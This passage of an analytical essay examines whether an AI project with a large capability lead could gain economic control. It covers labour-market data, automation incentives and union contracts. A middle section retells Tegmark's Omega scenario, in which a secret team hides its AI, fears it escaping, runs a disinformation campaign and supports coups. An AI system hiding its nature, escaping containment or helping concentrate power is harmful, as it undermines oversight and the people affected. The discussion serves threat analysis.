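The generality condition is the furthest from being met. A single model can now attempt everything in the first three rows, which no earlier machine could do. But GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure only digital work, which Jones and Tonetti estimate is about a third of the US economy. An AI with perfect scores on both tests might still be unable to do most jobs. A nurse, for example, has to lift patients as well as write discharge letters.

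### What has happened to freelancers

Even if AI fails most freelance projects, clients are already posting fewer of them. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports figures from the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by another 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

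AI can reduce demand for freelancers even if it can't replace one, because clients can use it to do small jobs themselves. A café owner who once paid someone $50 for a poster can now make one with ChatGPT, revising it until she likes it and correcting the opening hours. She supplies the context and checking that AI lacks when it works alone. Upwork's managers have told investors that AI is hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less.

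Vollna's figures probably overstate the effect of AI, because they include everything else that has changed on Upwork. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They found that demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by only about 7% after the release of ChatGPT, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

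Siddiq and Zhang also looked at how well a freelancer's profile, education, work history and client ratings predict who gets hired. In the most exposed kinds of work, these details became about 7.8% less useful as predictors, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. Some clients now seem to care less about who does the work and more about the price. AI could therefore push down the pay of skilled people well before it can do their jobs.

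Some freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours of work, a conclusion that benefits both companies. In other Upwork data, reported by Huxiu, contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, but the average contract paid 13% less. Both findings could be true because the two sources use different categories of work. A consultant who rebuilds a firm's marketing around AI may charge more than before, while someone who sells AI-made product pictures competes with everyone who has the same tools.

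### What has happened to employment

The clearest signs that AI is affecting ordinary jobs are among young workers. Portfolio cites earlier data in which AI caused a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25, especially in customer service and software development. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who have tracked young workers in their "Canaries" studies, put the employment gap between young people in the jobs most exposed to AI and their peers at 19%. This doesn't mean that 19% of those in exposed jobs lost them. The same update found no widespread displacement of workers.

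The cause is harder to establish than the gap. Firms that expect AI to improve may stop hiring beginners before it can do their work. They may also cut junior posts for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having hired too many programmers a few years earlier. Broady and colleagues' finding that exposure to AI doesn't automatically lead to job losses is a further reason for caution. Portfolio reports that companies that cut junior jobs over the past year and a half are starting to hire beginners again, because they can't fill every post with experienced people from other firms. If that continues, at least part of the gap may be temporary.

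Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of US jobs. The count could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out companies that don't mention AI and those that hire fewer people instead of cutting jobs.

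The US job market as a whole still shows no sign of mass replacement of workers. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025. The number of jobs on company and government payrolls fell by 6,000, but Berger considers that ordinary monthly noise.

These figures are good evidence that AI hasn't yet replaced most workers, but they are a poor guide to how soon it could. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy can look normal until shortly before machines take over the last tasks.

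### When researchers expect AI to do every job

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but they didn't give full automation of labor the same odds until 2116.

The test results give one possible reason for the gap. A researcher who has seen AI write a good legal memo may give an early date when asked about tasks. When asked about lawyers, she may also think of the client who leaves out an important fact, the judge who changes the timetable and the partner who has to sign the letter, and give a later date. But this can't by itself justify a gap of nearly 70 years, or even the 56 years in the group's latest survey, because a machine that could do every task could also deal with these situations.

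The dates are also unstable. In the survey a year earlier, the even-odds dates were 2060 for every task and 2164 for full automation of labor. In one year, the first date moved 13 years closer and the second 48. Forecasts that can change so much in a year are weak evidence for any particular date. The forecast for full automation deserves even less weight because it has to cover jobs like truck driving and surgery, which neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests.

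## How one project would turn the lead into economic power

If one project crossed the threshold, it would have a system that can do any job better and more cheaply than a person, but at first it would own no more land, factories or money than before. It could turn its lead into wealth by selling access to the system, renting out AI workers, running its own firms, or keeping the system for its own research and investment.

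### Selling access

Selling access is the quickest way to earn money, because AI companies already do it. The project supplies the compute, and customers do everything else, including connecting the system to their records. Selling access is also the most visible way, because anyone can buy access and test the system, including rivals, who can learn from its answers.

At first, a customer won't pay more for the system than it saves them. Suppose an insurer spends $50 million a year on claims clerks. It will switch to the AI only if that costs less. But once the clerks have gone, hiring and training new ones would cost $40 million on top of their annual expense, or $8 million a year spread over five years. The project could then charge up to $58 million a year before the insurer would be better off going back to clerks.

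Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that the leading AI companies could exploit it to capture the profits of firms that have reorganised around their systems. An insurer that expects this can ask for a long contract, keep some of its clerks or connect a second supplier. Even a worse system limits what the project can charge, as long as the insurer could manage with it.

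A developer can also refuse to sell, as OpenAI threatened to do to Cursor, a program that helps people write software using models from several AI companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026). On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to cut off Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

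The threat was weaker than it looked. Cursor's co-founder said that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, 2026). Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). But OpenAI has a competing program, Codex, and IDC thought the decision to withdraw the models had turned access to them into a competitive weapon.

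OpenAI then extended Cursor's access beyond the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will keep OpenAI's models and gain access to more advanced ones, with stronger protections on their use. OpenAI hasn't explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French news report, repeats speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect its $60 billion purchase.

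OpenAI couldn't do Cursor much harm while Cursor had other models to offer. A project past the threshold would have no equal, so a firm that lost access could lose its business to competitors that still had access. Carvalho fears that AI companies could punish firms or whole countries this way. They could do it secretly by giving a customer a worse version of the system. But every customer the project cuts off stops paying, and the others learn that they need an alternative.

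### Renting out AI workers

The project could sell finished work, such as a year of bookkeeping, instead of access to its AI. It would have to set up the AI for each job, check the results and pay for any mistakes, but it could charge almost as much as a person would. Customers who never meet the worker may not know it is an AI.

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagines such a plan in *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), an extract from his book *Life 3.0*. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega team, has built an AI called Prometheus that is very good at programming other AIs. One Friday, the team sets it to work improving itself. By that night it is ready to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, such as transcribing recordings.

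The Omegas earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend renting Amazon's computers, and they can reinvest the money about eight hours later. At that rate, $1,000 would become $1 million in just over three days. But they soon start to run out of tasks, and they can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of what the world pays for human labour.

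Larger customers would ask more questions. A hospital would want to know who was responsible if its new radiologist missed a tumour, and it would probably want to meet someone from the company. The project could rent out far more workers if it did so openly, but that would reveal what it had built.

### Running its own firms

A project that runs its own firms keeps all the profit, including the savings that would otherwise go to its customers. But it also needs everything else a firm needs, such as premises, licences and a way to reach buyers. People can see the firms, but they may not know who owns them.

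The Omegas first consider computer games, which they think could soon earn them $10 billion. They decide against games because these would run on customers' computers, and Prometheus might use them to escape. Instead, they start a media company that sells animated series for 49 cents an episode. It takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

That comes to about $37 billion a year, which would make the business one of the world's largest media companies but is less than 0.1% of what the world pays for labour. No media company can earn more than people are willing to spend on entertainment, so the Omegas have to enter one industry after another. They come to control firms that make batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots. Some of these industries are slow even with perfect designs. A new drug, for example, still has to go through trials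 on patients.

A project could also buy existing firms. SpaceX paid the $60 billion price for Cursor in shares, not cash. Fortune (2026) reports that the stock market valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion in June, so the price was equivalent to about 2.3% of its shares. If investors believed that a project was about to take over the economy, its shares might become valuable enough to pay for much of the takeover. But the sellers would have to accept those shares, and purchases on that scale are hard to hide.

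There is little evidence yet that AI can run a business. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes a 2025 trial at Anthropic in which a model made all the key decisions for a small online shop and failed to make a profit. That model is well out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about later systems and even weaker evidence about a system past the capability threshold.

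### Research and investment

A project that keeps the system to itself needs only compute and some money to start with. It is also the hardest to notice, since it has no customers.

Investment can pay quickly, but every trade needs someone on the other side. The Omegas expect to beat other investors, but new rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) limit what they can do. They decide they will earn far more by selling their own products. Later in the story, other investment firms find that their trading methods no longer work. Real firms that kept losing would trade less, leaving the winner with less to gain.

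An invention earns money only after someone builds it. Prometheus writes research reports, and the Omegas pass them to scientists and engineers at several sites, who test the ideas and make the products. Progress depends on how quickly these people can learn from the reports. Within two years, they are building much better computers than anyone else, and the Omegas use these computers only to improve Prometheus.

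The Omegas could speed this up by letting Prometheus run robot factories directly, but they fear it would escape. A project that doesn't trust its own AI therefore needs many more people, and any of them might work out what is going on.

### Where the Omegas depend on outsiders

At every step, the Omegas rely on people who could stop them but don't, because they either don't know what is happening or don't object.

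| Step in the story | Outsiders | Why they don't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Colleagues, the finance chief and the Omegas' families | They don't know about it |
| Online tasks | Amazon and the people who post tasks | They don't know that the workers are AIs with invented names |
| Media company | Viewers | They don't know who makes the series, and they enjoy them |
| Media company | Hired writers and spokespeople | They don't know about Prometheus |
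| Data centres | Builders and operators | They think they are running an ordinary cloud business |
| Research | Scientists and engineers | They think the reports come from colleagues at other sites |
| New firms | Patent offices and competitors | They don't know that one group controls all the firms |
| Layoffs | Displaced workers and local politicians | Many workers get jobs in community projects, and politicians get donations |
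| Political power | Voters | Most find that their lives are improving |

The early steps depend mainly on secrecy, which gets harder to keep as the business grows. If each supplier, contractor or employee has a 99.5% chance of never discovering the truth, and a single discovery would expose the plan, then the plan has a 61% chance of staying secret with 100 such people and less than a 1% chance with 1,000. In the story, people suspect that the media company has a powerful AI, but the Omegas mislead them with a disinformation campaign.

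The later steps depend more on people being content, which is expensive. Tegmark points out that the poorest half of the world earned only about 4% of global income before Prometheus, so the Omegas can win their support with a modest share of the profits. In a $100 trillion world economy, however, 4% is $4 trillion, so doubling these people's incomes would cost more than 100 times what the media company takes in after three months. A project could afford this only once it controlled a large part of the economy.

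Until then, the project would have to survive without perfect secrecy or enough money to win everyone over. The Omegas' chief executive warns them that powerful governments would do almost anything to shut them down or steal their code. A few governments resist violently, but coups and uprisings remove them. The plan might fail without the extraordinary skill at persuasion and planning that Tegmark gives Prometheus.

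### Whether one firm could run everything

The Omegas' empire keeps growing, but real firms usually stop growing at some point. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai argues that AI workers would remove most of the limits on firms' growth.

Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, and a firm that owns its supplier doesn't have to pay the supplier's mark-up. Suppose one company makes the only suitable battery for an electric car and another makes the only such car. To keep the example simple, production costs nothing, 100,000 people would take a free car, and each $1,000 added to the price loses 1,000 buyers. If each company sets its own most profitable price, the battery costs $50,000 and the car $75,000. They sell 25,000 cars and make a combined profit of about $1.9 billion. If they merge, the most profitable price for the car falls to $50,000. They then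 sell 50,000 cars and make $2.5 billion.

Dai argues that firms don't merge without limit because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Managers have to monitor staff, staff hide their mistakes, and people put their own careers ahead of the firm. If every worker were an AI whose only goal was to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. He thinks some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put one AI in charge, to outcompete countries that didn't.

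But this would concentrate power in one project only if its AI were much better than everyone else's. If ten firms had equally good AI, all ten could grow, with no reason to expect any particular one to win. Dai's argument is therefore best read as explaining how a project with a large lead could gain more from that lead. It doesn't explain how a project with a small lead could take over.

Very large firms might have new problems, too. If copies of one AI made every decision, a single flaw could affect every division at once, and the firm might miss ideas that a different system would have produced. Dai's argument also requires AIs that are loyal to their owner. The Omegas didn't trust Prometheus, so they had to keep paying for people and supervision.

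Even a perfectly loyal workforce may be unable to give headquarters all the information it needs. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a late delivery but may be unable to explain how. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI could overcome this problem.

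One economic model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Either headquarters or the local manager can own each café, and the owner has more reason to put effort into learning what works. If only the local manager can know what her neighbourhood likes, she should own the café. If AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can use, central ownership becomes more attractive, because headquarters can coordinate all the cafés.

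Headquarters also has to be able to process the data. With N cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, central ownership is certain to do better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

λ is how many times as productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with others. α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 20 of them, coordination has to make extra effort about six times as productive for the model to guarantee that central ownership does better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, about 1.2 times is enough. Central ownership may still do better below these figures.

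Some business history supports this. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters later used sales data from every store to decide what each should stock. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

This evidence is about chains of similar shops, which are much easier to run together than hospitals, farms and shipyards. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local, because rare situations leave little data to learn from and some decisions can't wait for headquarters. People may also insist on a human judge or therapist. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions would cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improved.

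Their model also does not specify who would own the larger firms. Walmart, for example, could buy access to an AI and use it to centralise its stores further. A project that sold access might therefore strengthen today's largest companies instead of replacing them.

Carvalho uses the term "AI black hole" for a scenario in which AI companies absorb the rest of the economy. Governments that want to win the AI race would exempt these companies from ordinary rules and help finance them. With cheaper financing than anyone else, the companies would buy land, power supplies, chipmakers and firms that use AI. Other firms would join them to benefit from the lighter rules and the state's protection.

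He considers this a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. It depends on advanced AI remaining expensive to build and hard to copy. If advanced AI becomes cheap, he expects more of the profit to go to firms that build products on top of AI models, as Google and Amazon earned more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a program whose users could choose models from several suppliers, is some evidence for this.

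### Whose cooperation the project needs

A project doing a small share of the world's work can buy chips and electricity like any other large company. To do a large share, it would need more than its suppliers can currently provide. Based on Epoch AI's figures, all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could do the work of only 140 million to 720 million people.

| Share of the world's jobs | People to replace | Chips needed, compared with all AI chips shipped through 2027 |
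|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 million | 4% to 21% |
| 10% | 300 million | 42% to more than twice the total |
| 50% | 1.5 billion | 2 to 11 times the total |

To do even a tenth of the world's jobs, a project would have to get a large part of its chips from companies that want them for their own AI.

The project would also need a lot of money and electricity. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2026, replacing 300 million people would take about 46 million chips. If each chip cost $30,000 and used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the chips would cost $1.4 trillion and use 70 gigawatts, about as much as 70 large nuclear reactors produce. Few lenders could finance that on their own, and many landowners and power companies would have to agree to the new sites.

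Leading AI companies already depend on their rivals. Clubic reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Clubic's figure is right and Epoch AI's total includes these payments, they make up more than a third of it. SpaceX could threaten to cut off Anthropic much as OpenAI threatened Cursor, though cutting it off would cost SpaceX $15 billion a year.

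With robots and its own factories, the project could replace some of the people it depends on, but not all of them:

| Who has to cooperate | What they provide | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Chips and the machines that make them | Its own factories, probably after several years |
| Power companies and landowners | Electricity, sites and minerals | Its own power stations, but it would still need land |
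| Lenders and shareholders | Money before profits arrive | Its own profits, once they are large enough |
| Customers | Income | Other firms in its own group, for some products |
| Banks | Accounts and payments | Its own bank, if regulators and other banks accept it |
| Courts | Enforcement of contracts and property rights | Nothing, unless it can use force |
| Staff | Office work, repairs and construction | The AI for office work at once, robots for the rest later |

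Chips would be among the hardest supplies to replace. In early 2025, Carvalho reported that TSMC in Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced processors and Samsung made the rest. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print these chips. A project that wanted to make its own chips would first have to buy ASML's machines or learn to build equally good ones. The Omegas make better computers within two years, but they have Prometheus's designs and many expert engineers.

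How quickly robots could replace people depends on how quickly the project could build them. If it started with 10,000 robots and doubled the number every year, it would have 100 million after about 13 years. If robots helped build more robots and the number doubled every three months, the project would reach 100 million in just over three years. In the meantime, it would need people to build the factories, mine the materials and repair the machines.

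The project might eventually stop needing human customers. *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical company that makes mining robots and sells them for steel, and another that mines steel and sells it for robots. The two could keep growing without selling anything to people. The essay says that people probably wouldn't set up such a loop on purpose, because there is no demand for it. But a project that wanted control over resources more than income would have a reason to. It would first have to sell enough to people to pay for the initial mines and factories.

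Robots can't replace banks and courts so easily. OpenAI controls its own servers, so it could have cut off Cursor without anyone's help, but it would need a court to make a customer pay an overdue bill. A project that owned a mine in another country would depend on that country's courts and police to recognise its ownership. Buying more of the economy would increase this dependence, because more of the project's wealth would be in land, patents, shares and debts, which have value only as long as other people respect its claim to them.

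## Whether people would withhold their cooperation

Millions of people could stop a project, but only if enough of them refused to deal with it. Many would have good reason to refuse, since cooperating would help make their own work unnecessary. But one person's refusal rarely changes the outcome, and it costs that person a wage or a saving.

### Why firms would buy AI that hurts them all

A project's main customers would be firms that want to cut their wage bills. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would replace their workers if they knew that people without wages would buy less from them. In their model, several identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how many of its workers to replace with AI. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the money it saves, but all the firms share the lost sales when that worker spends less.

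Suppose ten equal firms serve a market, and automating one job saves the employer $40,000 a year. The worker used to spend much of her pay on the ten firms' products, so their combined sales fall by $60,000, or $6,000 each. Her employer still gains $34,000, but the ten firms together lose $20,000. A single firm that owned the whole market would lose the full $60,000 in sales, so it would not automate the job.

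Every firm can see this coming and still does best to automate. If the other nine keep their workers, it gains $34,000 by automating. If the other nine automate one job each, it loses $54,000 in sales whatever it does, and automating still makes it $34,000 better off. In general, when every job is equally easy to automate, a firm automates if

saving per job > lost sales per job / number of firms

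but the firms gain as a group only if the saving is larger than all the lost sales. The gap between the two conditions widens as the number of firms grows.

The model depends on strong assumptions about demand. It assumes that workers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products, that the firms' owners spend nothing on them, that wages don't fall, and that laid-off workers replace only part of their lost income.

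Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies. To apply them to the example, suppose the worker earned $100,000 and finds no other job, the AI costs $60,000, and workers spend 60% of their income on the ten firms' products.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Does the firm still automate? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income for everyone | Sales rise by the same amount whether or not the firm automates | Yes, for the same $34,000 |
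| 25% tax on profits | The gain falls to $25,500 | Yes |
| Workers receive half of all profits | The firm's share of the lost sales rises to about $6,900 | Yes |
| Agreement among the firms | Each firm can gain $34,000 by breaking it | Yes |
| Retraining that replaces half the lost income | Lost sales fall to $30,000 | Yes, but the ten firms now gain $10,000 together |
| Tax of $54,000 on each automated job | The firm loses $20,000 by automating | No |

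Only the tax on automation, which needs a government, makes the firm bear the full cost of its decision. An agreement to limit automation fails even though all the firms would benefit from it. Seven of the ten firms would together bear $42,000 of the lost sales from each automated job, so they would do better as a group to automate less. But each member would do even better by leaving the group, and the others would have trouble checking how much it had automated.

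Firms would have no reason to hold back if AI became cheap enough. If the AI cost $10,000 instead of $60,000, automating the job would save $90,000, which is more than the $60,000 in lost sales. Even a monopoly would then automate it. The worker would still lose her wage, but a project with a very cheap system would face little risk of its business customers withholding their cooperation.

There is no good test of the model yet. If it is right, profits should fall in competitive industries that lay off many workers, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs haven't been large enough to show this. They do cite firms already acting on the incentive. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

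### When firms follow one another

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes an economy in which a firm's best choice depends on what other firms do. A firm pays for rented AI only when it has customers, but it has to pay its staff even in a bad month. However, a firm with a full team earns more from each extra customer, because people can tailor the service, check the AI's work and take responsibility for it. Keeping the team is therefore worthwhile only if the market is large enough, which depends on the wages that other firms pay.

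Using the values from the central example, suppose each firm in a city pays $1 million a year in wages, and AI could replace 37.5% of its staff. A firm that keeps its full team then spends $375,000 more a year on staff than one that automates, but it earns an extra 15 cents for each dollar of local demand.

If every firm keeps its team, demand is $2.61 million per firm. A full team then earns its firm an extra $391,500, so it is worth keeping. If every firm automates, local demand falls by 61 cents for each dollar of lost wages, to about $2.38 million per firm. A full team would then earn its firm only about $357,000 extra, so no firm rehires. The same city with the same technology can therefore stay in either state.

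Firms' expectations can move the city from one state to the other, because firms reorganise at different times and can't reorganise again every month. A law office that expects its neighbours to lay off staff next year will plan for a smaller market and automate now. Its former employees then spend less, which gives the next firm more reason to automate too. If the office expects its neighbours to rehire, it may rebuild its own team before they do.

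Better AI can also tip the city into automation by reducing the extra amount that a full team earns. A government could counter this by paying firms to keep their teams, buying services that people have checked, or temporarily taxing AI that works unattended. In a fully automated city, a subsidy of about $18,000 a year per firm would be just enough to make rehiring worthwhile. The government could stop paying once about 52% of firms had full teams, as long as firms expected the recovery to continue. If they were pessimistic, it would have to pay for longer.

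However, expectations matter only within a narrow range. With these values, both states are possible only if AI can replace between about 36% and 39% of the staff. Below that range firms keep their teams, and above it they automate regardless of what their neighbours do. In the scenario where wages matter most to local demand, the range is 55% to 63%. The range narrows if wages fall as firms lay people off. Banerjee and Wang present these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, but a system that could do every job would be far above either range. It might also serve customers better than a full team could, which would remove the reason for keeping one.

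### Lower prices and more investment

Both models can make it look as if money disappears when a worker loses her job. Albrecht (2026) disputes this in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a widely read Citrini Research essay that imagined an AI-driven economic crisis in 2028. He argues that every dollar of output is income for someone, so if workers get less, owners get more. The owners spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres. AI also lowers prices, which lets people buy more.

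This objection is partly right about *The AI Layoff Trap*. In the example, the employer pays $60,000 for the AI, and the AI company passes some of that on to its own staff and suppliers, who may buy the ten firms' products. The model leaves this spending out. One version does include firms' owners spending some of their profits in the industry. That makes the problem smaller, but to remove it in the example, owners would have to spend $60,000 out of a $40,000 saving.

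Lower prices help buyers more than they help the firms. In the model, the industry's total sales in dollars depend on how much people have to spend, so if AI lets firms produce more, the price falls and total sales stay the same. Each firm then has an extra reason to automate, because it hopes to take customers from its rivals, but when they all automate, none of them gains customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that people would get more for their money, so lower profits wouldn't necessarily mean lower living standards.

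*The Reverse Big Push* avoids part of the objection because it describes a local market, where the money goes to an AI company and to owners who may live elsewhere. This is a reasonable model of one city but a less realistic one of the whole world, because money that leaves one city arrives in another.

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an entire economy, including prices and investment. They find that AI could cause a slump or a boom, depending on how central banks and governments respond. If policymakers do nothing, income moves from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to wealthy owners, who save more. Firms expect weak sales and invest less, so output can fall even as productivity rises. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, firms invest more and output grows.

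The central bank might struggle to maintain full employment. When firms need fewer workers, full employment requires lower real wages (wages adjusted for inflation). Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise for real wages to fall. Later, weak spending by workers could require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which support workers' incomes and make them cheaper to employ.

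An outright collapse requires more extreme assumptions. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives an example in which workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5% and output falls by nearly half, even though prices drop by 30%. Output falls because owners already have almost everything they want and don't invest their savings. To prevent the fall, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. Imas thinks shrinking output is unlikely, because people keep finding new things to buy and governments would probably step in.

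A milder fall in spending seems more plausible. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) estimates that rapid adoption of AI would reduce consumption by 5% to 12% over ten years if governments did nothing. The effect would be modest if firms adopted AI gradually and layoffs caused few further layoffs.

Even a severe slump wouldn't make firms refuse AI, since they need to cut costs most when sales are falling. But it would hurt the project by leaving its customers with less money to spend, including on AI.

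### What unions have won

A union can sometimes solve the problem that makes a voluntary agreement fail, because one contract can bind all the employers in an industry. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have such a contract with USMX, an employers' group. The *Master Contract* binds shipping lines and terminal operators from Maine to Texas, so no port there can win business by automating while its neighbours keep their workers.

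The dockworkers also have a lot of bargaining power, since a strike can close ports along the whole coast. In October 2024, 45,000 of them stopped work for three days, and the employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The dispute over automation lasted until January 2025. According to an unnamed source in Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025), employers gained more freedom to introduce technology but have to hire new workers when they do, and full automation is ruled out.

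S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract already banned fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only with protections such as retraining or new work assignments. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) keeps the old terms in force until 30 September 2030 unless the new agreement changes them.

Automation is harder to reverse than to prevent. West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which had already accepted automated terminals. S&P Global reported that this union had less success in offsetting the effects in its 2023 negotiations. It did win rules on how many mechanics these terminals must employ.

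Hollywood actors have won a limit on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that aren't copies of a particular actor. According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, producers may use them only if the characters bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital copy. The union can take disputes to an arbitrator. It can then ask for more money than an actor would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

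Actors have bargaining power because studios need their faces and voices, and need their consent to copy them. According to their union, SAG-AFTRA, they won their first AI protections in 2023 after a 118-day strike. But the new limit would protect them least against a system that crosses the general-capability threshold, because a producer could argue that an AI performer better than any actor brings significant additional value.

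Writers seem to have less power than dockworkers. They won their first AI rules with a 148-day strike in 2023, and their 2026 contract mostly keeps those rules. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that minimum pay will rise a total of 10.5% over four years, far less than the dockworkers' 62% over six. According to the writers' union (WGA, 2026), a union president said the writers had negotiated "in the face of industry contraction", which weakens the threat of a strike because studios are already making less.

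| Workers | Limit on automation | Contract ends | Source of bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | No full automation, and new hires when employers add technology | 30 September 2030 | A strike can close the ports |
| Film and television actors | Synthetic performers only for "significant additional value" | 30 June 2030 | Studios need their faces, voices and consent |
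| Film and television writers | The 2023 rules, plus notice when studios license scripts for AI training | 1 May 2030 | Studios need new scripts, but the industry is shrinking |

These contracts bind only the employers that sign them. A new company that made films entirely with AI, like the Omegas' animation business, could ignore the actors and writers and compete with the studios that employ them. Dockworkers are safer from this kind of competition, because a newcomer can't easily build another port.

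### Workers who won't train their replacements

Workers could also refuse to teach an AI how they do their jobs. This might slow a project down where the work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down.

The writers' contract covers one form of this teaching. If a studio licenses scripts to train AI, it must notify the union in writing. This gives the union a chance to object or ask for money, which is much weaker than a right to refuse.

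Without a union, a refusal to train AI is easy to get around. If 990 of the 1,000 clerks who know a job refuse to teach it, the project can learn from the other ten and sell the result to every employer. An employer that expects to save $40,000 a year could offer each departing clerk $20,000 to stay for three months and explain the work. A clerk who expects to lose her job anyway has little reason to turn this down. Refusal works best when each workplace has knowledge the project can't get elsewhere.

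### Buyers who prefer people

Customers could keep people in work by paying extra for human service. They wouldn't need to organize, because each purchase helps someone keep a job whatever other customers do. But some customers who prefer a person may not be willing to pay the difference. If a session with a human therapist costs $150 and one with an equally skilled AI costs $10, a patient would choose the human only if they valued the human presence at more than $140 a session.

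Nobody knows how much business such preferences would protect. Banerjee and Wang assume that human teams earn more per customer, but they chose the size of the difference to illustrate their model rather than measuring it. The preference is probably strongest where the customer meets the worker, as in therapy, teaching or live music. Few people care whether a person or a machine does work they never see, such as checking a factory's invoices.

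Buyers also need to know whom they are paying before they can withhold their business, and the Omegas' first customers didn't know. A customer who has lost her job may have to choose the cheaper AI even if she would rather deal with a person.

### Whether bargaining power would last

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and other institutions as AI replaces them, even without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Employers bargain with workers partly because a strike would deprive them of labor they need, and governments listen to taxpayers partly because they need the revenue. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, people would have much less to withhold.

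Each robot a project built and each job it automated would leave fewer people who could stop it. This is a serious objection to taking comfort in how many people the project would need at first.

But bargaining power doesn't have to decline steadily. If AI did 95% of the work at a port, the crews who did the rest could still shut it down. In Gans and Goldfarb's model of jobs, the tasks that people keep can become more valuable as machines take over the others. The last workers might therefore have a lot of power until the project no longer needed them.

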